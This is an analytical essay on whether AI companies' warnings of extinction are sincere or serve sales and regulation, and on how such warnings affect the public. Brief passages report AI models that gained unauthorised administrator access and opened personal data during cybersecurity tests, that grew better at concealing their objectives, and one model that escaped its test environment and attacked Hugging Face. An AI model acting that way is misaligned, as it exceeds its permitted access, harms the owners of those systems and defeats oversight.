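Advertisements are a more direct test of whether developers use fear to win customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials suggest uses such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. This counts fairly strongly against the idea that fear sells AI to the general public. It is much weaker evidence about investors, who presumably don't base their decisions on commercials.

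### Before there was a company to promote

In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. Neither man had an AI lab to promote, so these statements are fairly strong evidence that the warnings didn't begin as advertising. They are weaker evidence about why Altman repeated his warning later. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that some "great companies" would come first.

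Musk's litigation against OpenAI has brought some private messages to light, which should be better evidence than public statements, but they add only a little to the blog post. In a lawsuit he later dropped, Musk alleged that Altman had emailed him in 2015 to say that they would "aggressively support all regulation". In another email from that year, which became public through the litigation, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both emails are consistent with sincere fear, but Altman was writing to a man whose support he wanted and who was already famous for fearing AI, so he had a reason to write them even if he wasn't afraid.

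Another sort of private evidence comes from a 2014 dinner described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes. Zuckerberg invited Musk and several Facebook researchers to his house in Palo Alto to persuade Musk that his fears about AI made little sense. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He evidently expected Musk's warnings to bring trouble from governments, which is moderate evidence against the idea that executives see such warnings as a route to favourable rules. Musk insisted that he genuinely believed AI was dangerous, but according to Metz, nobody could quite tell whether he meant it or was posturing.

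### How the tone changed as the money grew

If warnings attracted money, one would expect more of them as the sums grew. For a while, Altman's warnings became milder instead. In January 2023 he described his worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, answering a similar question under oath before senators, he didn't mention extinction. By November he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In September 2024, the only downside he specified in *The Intelligence Age* was upheaval in the labour market.

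Dario Amodei's public statements shifted the same way at first. In October 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. When an interviewer asked again in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term p(doom), the usual shorthand for such estimates, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Lovely concluded that AI companies no longer needed frightening stories to attract investors or engineers, if they ever had.

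In 2024 this was good evidence against the claim about money. It is weaker now because, in the year Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei gave some of his gravest warnings and asked for the slowdown he had rejected two years earlier. Someone who believes him can answer that the signs of danger had also multiplied by then.

Critics sometimes rely on closer coincidences. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* treats Amodei's essay of January 2026 as a pitch deck as well as a warning, and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after he published it. The essay may have helped, but arranging that much funding presumably takes longer than 17 days. Such timing is also quite likely to occur by chance. Suppose Anthropic raises money twice a year and Amodei publishes on random dates. The chance that any one essay falls in the 17 days before a funding round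 is 2 × 17/365, or about 9 per cent. He published at least four long essays in 2026, so a critic free to choose among them would have a chance of 1 − 0.907⁴, or about 32 per cent, of finding at least one that fell within 17 days before a round.

### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

In 2023 Altman urged US senators to require licences and outside audits for powerful AI. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

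Lovely cites a November 2023 investigation which found that Microsoft, an ally of OpenAI, had meanwhile been influential in an unsuccessful campaign to keep foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, out of the EU's AI Act. Altman also lobbied in Europe. He threatened to pull OpenAI out if the rules became too onerous, then quickly withdrew the threat.

Some of this is less contradictory than it sounds, because Altman wanted rules for future models. In May 2023 the software company Humanloop published an account of a conversation in which he said that regulating existing models would be a big mistake. The text was later replaced by a notice that OpenAI had requested its removal. In November he said publicly that existing models were "fine" and that heavy regulation probably wouldn't be necessary for the next couple of generations either. These statements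 are consistent with a sincere fear of future systems alone, but also with a preference for keeping regulation several years away.

Altman's 2025 testimony is harder to reconcile with what he said before. A company that used fear to shut out small competitors should have wanted licences more as cheaper rivals caught up. The reversal is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI wanted mild rules rather than strict ones. It also suggests that by 2025 Altman feared extinction less than losing the lead, though he may have sincerely changed his mind.

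California's SB 1047 allows a cleaner comparison because it was an actual bill about catastrophic risk. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading developers and spared most small ones. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments to soften the bill, got some of them, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

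OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence that it wasn't using fear to obtain strict rules. It also counts against the distraction theory, because a company that wanted legislators to think about distant catastrophe instead of bias or copyright should have welcomed the year they spent on the bill. A critic could say that the talk was meant to distract people without producing any legislation. That is possible, but the theory is then about avoiding regulation in general. Anthropic's cautious support fits sincere fear better than OpenAI's opposition does, although Anthropic first made sure the bill would burden it less.

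But Anthropic, which had once promised to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". TNW (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

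Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company will publish reports on catastrophic risk, with some redactions, and will "aim" to have independent outsiders review them. Reporting on a danger is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing work because of it. In September, Coxon accused the company of racing. In response, Anthropic promoted its safeguards and its support for industry-wide measures, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

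Dropping the promise is moderate evidence that Anthropic won't give up its position out of fear. It is much weaker evidence about whether the fear is fake, since the company may distrust its rivals more than itself. In November Anthropic did delay its next model unilaterally, which would be better evidence of fear if its shares hadn't gone up.

### What Anthropic told investors

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that talk about extinction had done Anthropic very little harm before it sold shares. The article appeared on 9 September, nearly seven weeks before the company's prospectus became public. Company officers and directors are legally responsible for what they tell potential investors in a prospectus. The article predicted that Anthropic would describe the risk of extinction in safer language about regulation, reputation and liability.

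The prediction was half right. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that an accident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. But Anthropic also explicitly named existential risks to humanity and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern, as Nolan reported.

Those plain words are weaker evidence than they seem, because securities law gives companies a reason to list too many risks. If a disaster happens and the shares fall, investors may sue over a danger the company failed to mention, whereas adding a sentence to a long document costs almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious AI accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that leaving out the warning would then give investors a 20 per cent chance of winning $5 billion in a lawsuit. The omission costs the company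 an average of 0.01 × 0.2 × $5 billion, or $10 million. If the chance of an accident is only one in 10,000, the average cost is still $100,000. A lawyer who thinks extinction absurd would therefore want the sentence anyway, since it also covers lesser disasters after which investors could sue. Its inclusion is very weak evidence that the company is either sincere or marketing itself.

The incentive doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28 per cent. SpaceX, which also builds AI and faced the same law, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15 per cent. Some of the difference comes from problems specific to Anthropic, such as its court fight with the Pentagon.

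According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that models were getting better at concealing their objectives, that its ability to measure alignment might decline, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A model's hacking ability may impress some buyers, but few want software that conceals its objectives or that nobody can insure. Even allowing for the influence of lawyers, these disclosures count somewhat against the idea that Anthropic describes its models as dangerous to advertise how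 powerful they are.

They count less against the idea that Anthropic talks about danger to advertise how careful it is. A locksmith can profit from talk about burglary without exaggerating the strength of burglars. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company courts business customers by stressing safety, and it presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers. This version of the claim about money fits Anthropic best, and the prospectus is moderate evidence for it. The fit is imperfect because, The Straits Times reported, Anthropic admitted in a draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

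None of this shows that Hubinger's September post was a planned advertisement. State of AI argues that banks preparing to sell shares in a company worth up to $2 trillion would never want its head of alignment research to announce that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. That is fairly strong evidence against a stunt. The article also treats Anthropic's initial silence as a sign that the company was caught off guard, which is less convincing because Anthropic did reply.

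### OpenAI's policy chief asks for calm

By April 2026 OpenAI was openly complaining about frightening talk about AI. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and the man police arrested had allegedly written a manifesto about extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He criticised both those who promise everyone a beachside home and the "doomers", whom he accused of a very dark view of humanity. He wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

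Promoting AI was already his job as OpenAI's policy chief. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes an "AI populist" agenda he had published in January, which called AI "a basic right". In the month he made his complaint, however, OpenAI released policy proposals that named loss of human control among the risks to monitor, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* (2026). OpenAI was still warning people, but he wanted the public to hear more about the benefits.

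Gizmodo described a reversal in which executives who had used warnings partly as a sales tactic were now telling everyone to calm down. That may be right, but if warnings and requests for calm both count as salesmanship, no statement by OpenAI could count against the theory. The claim about money did lead to a testable prediction, that companies would warn less once fear put buyers off. Lehane's remarks fit that prediction, but they fit equally well with the simpler view that fear had never been good for sales.

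Lehane's remarks are clearer evidence about whether OpenAI wanted strict rules. A month later he told Axios (2026) that "bad politics" could crush AI companies unless they shared the wealth they created. He also said they need light regulation and government contracts. Companies with those needs have little to gain from frightening the public. This is strong evidence that OpenAI, at least by 2026, wasn't spreading fear to obtain strict rules, and it is consistent with the company's opposition to SB 1047.

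Anthropic seems to have had similar worries about its customers and neighbours. Before the prospectus came out, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would describe public hostility to its products and data centres as a key risk to the business. People dislike AI for many reasons besides the risk of extinction, including jobs and electricity bills, so we can't tell from the hostility how much harm the warnings did.

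## What the language does to the public, the press and governments

An analyst can call Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate alarming, but can't tell from his wording whether it alarmed anyone or whether anyone it alarmed did anything about it.

Experiments give the clearest evidence of how the language affects people. Researchers randomly assign participants to read either a warning or another text, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from what they read. Researchers can't run this kind of experiment on institutions like parliaments, so they have to rely on weaker methods, such as tracking what newspapers print and following a distinctive phrase from its source into political speeches.

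### Do extinction headlines distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading warnings of extinction makes people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

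Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In Study 1 the researchers asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then realised that this question might confuse an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's average ratings.

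| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

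Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would make three or four look significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so they corrected for the number of tests. Of the effects in the table, only 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remained significant. Extinction headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point out of five more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of the effect distraction would have.

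Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In Study 3 the same rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one from each category.

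This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislative agendas, research budgets and lobbying, which many critics have in mind, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk 8 out of 10, while a committee with time for six hearings has to divide the hearings between them. Hoes's wording was more careful than the article's title when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

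The control group also differs from ordinary newspaper readers because it read nothing. An editor who runs a story about extinction has to leave out another one. If the omitted story was about biased hiring software, the newspaper's readers never learn about the software, even though the extinction story did nothing to reduce their concern about bias.

### The distraction argument in parts

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the argument that talk of existential risk distracts institutions from the harm AI does today. In their reconstruction, such talk has four effects that draw attention away from this harm. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

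| Alleged effect | Main reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. |
| Executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | Executives have long dominated such debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. |
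| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline. |
| Politicians legislate for future systems | Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk. |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so people who worry about different risks may want to spend the same money differently. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

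Critics could be right even if only some of the four effects are real. If talk of extinction changed only what politicians worked on, it would still be a distraction, whatever happened to investment. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on evidence that attention to present harms held steady or grew. That evidence doesn't rule out distraction, which depends on how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. Interest in biased algorithms could have doubled since 2022 and still be lower than it would otherwise have been.

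They acknowledge that Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, and argue, plausibly, that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems. A researcher could test this by comparing hearings, grants and regulators' staff in countries where the warnings received much attention and countries where they received little.

### Which messages make people act

Campaigners who want stricter rules worry instead that warnings of extinction don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling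 of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who work for organisations such as the Seismic Foundation. They wrote their paper to find ways to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see those messages fail, although the campaign they recommend depends on that result.

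Their method ranks messages against one another, and everyone in the survey read at least one message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 14 per cent after one about extinction and 20 per cent after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank last even though it increased signatures by 40 per cent. A few of their claims also go further than their results. They write in the abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people turn away from reminders of death.

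A randomised trial in Britain supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes how Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the most effective topic, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that reading about extinction made 14 per cent of people willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

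Catastrophic messages look more useful when researchers compare them with no message. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk raised people's estimates of the risk more than hopeful or mixed ones did. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they persuaded people that regulation could work. But fearful messages also increased that support, and they had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The nuclear disarmament activists Benford studied faced a similar conflict between stressing how severe the threat was and persuading people that action could work.

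People may support a policy without acting on it. In experiments where chatbots tried to persuade people, the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions. It is therefore risky to infer from Hoes and Gilardi's ratings that extinction headlines lead people to write to legislators.

Campaigners can also combine the topics. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), both conservatives and liberals in focus groups held in July and August found one sequence compelling. It starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes. Learning what the ending contributes would require playing the sequence without it to another group.

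Politicians may react differently from the public. The blogger who described the British trial says that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. It isn't clear whether another message would have persuaded more of them. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), researchers have studied political elites less than the public or AI experts. This is unfortunate because politicians are the most important audience for the claim about favourable rules.

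### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The sales-pitch hypothesis is about warnings from companies, but there seems to be no published experiment comparing how people respond to the same extinction warning from an AI company and from an independent scientist. People may discount a warning from a company that profits from AI, or they may find it more convincing because companies so rarely criticise their own products. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42 per cent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. It is therefore plausible that at least some people would discount a company's warning.

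Existing studies of messages about AI existential risk vary the source and the content together. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner or an ordinary Wired article. If Russell's readers reacted more strongly, the cause could be his reputation or his argument. *AI x-risk in the news* suggests that reputable outlets raise concern more. Average concern rose by more than 2.5 points out of ten after people saw an item from The Economist, but each outlet's item had different content. A 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans did vary the messenger separately, but the messengers were a scientist and a journalist, and the topic was AI's effect on the environment.

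Prior knowledge also seems to affect how people respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 per cent lowered them. The participants had all chosen to attend, so the general public might react differently.

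To test the sales-pitch hypothesis directly, researchers could show some participants a warning attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, show others the same warning attributed to a university scientist, and show a control group no warning. They could then ask everyone how capable they thought Claude was and whether they would pay for it or buy Anthropic's shares. If the company's warning increased these measures, it would work as an advertisement, whatever Anthropic had intended. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the perceived power of AI in Study 2, but their main article doesn't report the answers.

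### What newspapers printed and whom they quoted

Most people encounter developers' warnings through the press. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to label the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind. "Warn", for example, implies a speaker and a message. Semantic frames are narrower than Entman's frames.

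After the launch, the number of articles about AI rose from 132 to 842 a month. The share containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380. Most of that increase came from the growth in AI coverage overall, but the tone also changed, as the warning frame became three times as common relative to other frames.

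Two people also coded 400 of the sentences about danger by hand. One found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and the other that it rose from 31 to 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other misuse of particular products. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to about 30 per cent.

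Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to show what caused the change. Their data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out, so the statement can't explain it. The open letter calling for a pause, published that March, may have contributed, and the chatbots themselves may have too, by giving journalists new frauds to report.

In earlier American coverage, writers more often presented AI as a race than as a source of killer robots. For Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the researchers searched American news from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. They looked for four frames, which they identified by keywords:

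| Frame | Times found |
|---|---|
| AI as a race or contest | 1,702 |
| A world without work | 688 |
| An economic gold rush | 670 |
| Killer robots | 480 |

More than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four. The killer-robots frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was very active. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that campaigners can influence coverage. "Existential risk" was one of the search terms for killer robots, alongside "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war", so these counts can't show how often journalists wrote about extinction. They do show that the American press used the language of an AI race before ChatGPT, so developers' recent statements didn't introduce it.

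Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, asked whose views on existential risk appear in British newspapers. She found 196 relevant articles from the six months after ChatGPT's launch, most of which mentioned existential risk only in passing, and analysed five closely. Those five cited only men from rich countries, often Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, and usually treated academics and technology executives as a single group of experts. She chose the five for their variety, so they can't show how common these patterns were. For numbers, she relied on a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, who found that 33 per cent of the sources in British coverage of AI came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. That study covered AI in general, long before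 the warnings of 2023.

Horváthová writes that only one of the five articles, an opinion piece in The Guardian, really questioned the motives of people who warn of extinction. But she also quotes a line in the Daily Mail article that Silicon Valley "once again cynically follows money". Readers of that article got both the warning and a reason to distrust the industry, and counting the people newspapers quote can't show which one those readers remembered.

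### From a campaign statement to political speeches

Two prominent politicians repeated the extinction statement within four months. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. Later that month, Oliver Dowden repeated it in a speech to the United Nations and claimed an "expert consensus". That gave the statement more authority than it had, because hundreds of signatures don't make a consensus when other experts publicly disagree. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of existential risk from AI also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

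Exact repetition is strong evidence of where a phrase came from. Many people might compare AI with nuclear war, but they wouldn't independently write "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Repetition is weaker evidence that the phrase influenced what the politicians decided. A speechwriter who already wants to argue for international rules will look for a supporting quotation, and this one was short and had famous signatories.

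The order of events also limits what the statement can explain. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. In Britain, the idea of an "existential threat" had already reached Downing Street. One of Horváthová's five articles, published in the Scottish newspaper The Herald on 29 May 2023, the day before the statement came out, mentioned that the prime minister had met leading figures from the AI industry to discuss it. For anyone studying developers' influence, that meeting is a better lead than either speech, because the statement came from a campaign group and many of its signatories were academics.

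To show that a warning changed a decision, a researcher would need a policy that changed afterwards and drafts, minutes or interviews that connect the change to the warning. Speeches alone don't show that securitization succeeded either.

### Public opinion in 2026

Many people had become wary of AI by 2026, often for reasons that had little to do with extinction. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 British adults in which 42 per cent said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities.

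It is less clear whether people have become more worried about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that about 60 per cent were concerned and that the figure was steady. However, the blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, for a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The figures can't both describe the same trend, though differences in the questions might explain the gap.

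Awareness may be rising even if concern isn't. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risks, found that 34 per cent of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The post suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI caused the increase, but presents this as a personal feeling.

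Polls like these can't separate the effect of developers' warnings from the effect of the events the warnings were about. In the summer of 2026, for example, Americans could read in the same week about models breaking into real computer systems and about executives calling for a slowdown. A survey that asked the same people the same questions every week could do better. If one had been running on 8 September, researchers could have compared people who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post with people who didn't. People who follow AI news were probably more worried already, but researchers could have adjusted for that using each person's answers from the week before.

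## Keeping the wording of a warning apart from its truth

Neither public concern about AI nor the motives of the people who raise it show whether the concern is justified. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning people that fires kill, but the warning is true. Sincerity isn't a reliable guide either. Thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on a particular day in October 1844. Some farmers among them left their crops unharvested, which is strong evidence that they believed the prediction, but it was wrong.

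A private email proving that Dario Amodei is terrified of AI would be some evidence of danger, because he sees data that outsiders don't, but the data would be much better evidence.

### Alarmist compared with what?

An analyst who promises to study only the language of a warning can easily break that promise by calling it "alarmist" or "exaggerated". To exaggerate is to say more than the facts support, so the analyst needs an estimate of the facts to make that judgement. Evan Hubinger's "above 10 per cent" is at least a thousand times too high if the real chance of extinction within a decade is one in 10,000, but the same words are rather mild if the chance is 40 per cent. Similarly, an analyst needs some idea of how dangerous AI is to say that Jensen Huang played down the danger by comparing AI to a microwave oven.

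An analyst who wants to use these words should state an estimate of the risk and defend it. Otherwise, they can look for exaggeration they can identify without one. Oliver Dowden's phrase "expert consensus", for example, overstated support for the extinction statement, whether or not its signatories were right. Analysts can also check whether speakers claim more than their own evidence supports.

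### Bareis and colleagues' 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked which unstated assumptions make catastrophic futures with AI seem plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or "uncontrollable" AI. The search produced 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reviewing the abstracts, then rejected 29 of those after reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81, using a shared coding sheet.

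Their first finding is that many of the papers anthropomorphise AI, treating it as a competitor to humans and measuring its progress with games and benchmarks. A "considerable proportion" connect loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. One paper suggests that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The criticism of those papers is fair, but AI may not need to be conscious to cause a disaster. Bareis and colleagues also quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, whose argument requires only that a system outdo people in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

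They also found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. They argue that such numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity", make the people who give them look like experts and imply that somebody must act. One of their examples is an estimate that language agents, which are AI systems built on language models, could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. That number is reassuring, so spurious precision can be used to play down a risk as well as to warn of one.

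Third, almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, ownership and politics on which AI development depends. One exception was a paper by David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful. This omission is probably the most useful finding, because it helps readers know which premises to look for. But supplying the missing context wouldn't necessarily make catastrophe less plausible. A shortage of chips could slow AI development, while competition for investors could lead companies to neglect safety.

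Bareis and colleagues list "existential" and "going rogue" among the dramatic expressions that grab attention, but these are close to the terms they searched for. They report their main findings with words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts. They conclude that the futures described in the papers they reviewed are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise, yet they also write that such futures "can neither be proven or disproven". Their review may show that many papers argue badly, but a badly argued conclusion can still be true. They call the narratives in many of the papers "alarmist", which assumes that the danger is smaller than the papers suggest.

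Bareis and colleagues coded only academic writing, a set of 81 journal articles, and they acknowledge that the two databases they used leave out some publications and scientific views. They also write that powerful companies promote talk of human-level AI to raise their own value. That may be true, but they can't have learnt it by coding those articles. Someone studying developers could still use their questions, such as whether a text presents growth in AI's abilities as exponential and whether its author gains from attention to AI.

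### A premise that aged within a year

A judgement that a warning is far-fetched depends on what AI can do at the time. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi examined three things he thinks a catastrophe would require: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He concluded that "none of the prerequisite phenomena have materialised". He argued that progress had followed a smooth curve and came from money and computing power that humans allocated, not from AI improving itself.

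He also pointed to diminishing returns. Spending on AI research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The fall in MMLU gains is weak evidence because the exam has a maximum score of 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. El Louadi conceded that data through 2025 couldn't rule out a later acceleration.

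Less than a year later, there was evidence of one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

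Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also made Anthropic look good when it was about to sell shares. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the company's interest in the finding doesn't make it false.

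This evidence undermines El Louadi's claim that AI progress shows no acceleration and comes only from resources that humans supply. But METR studied a company where AI helps human researchers, so El Louadi could still be right that no AI had ever achieved sustained, autonomous self-improvement.

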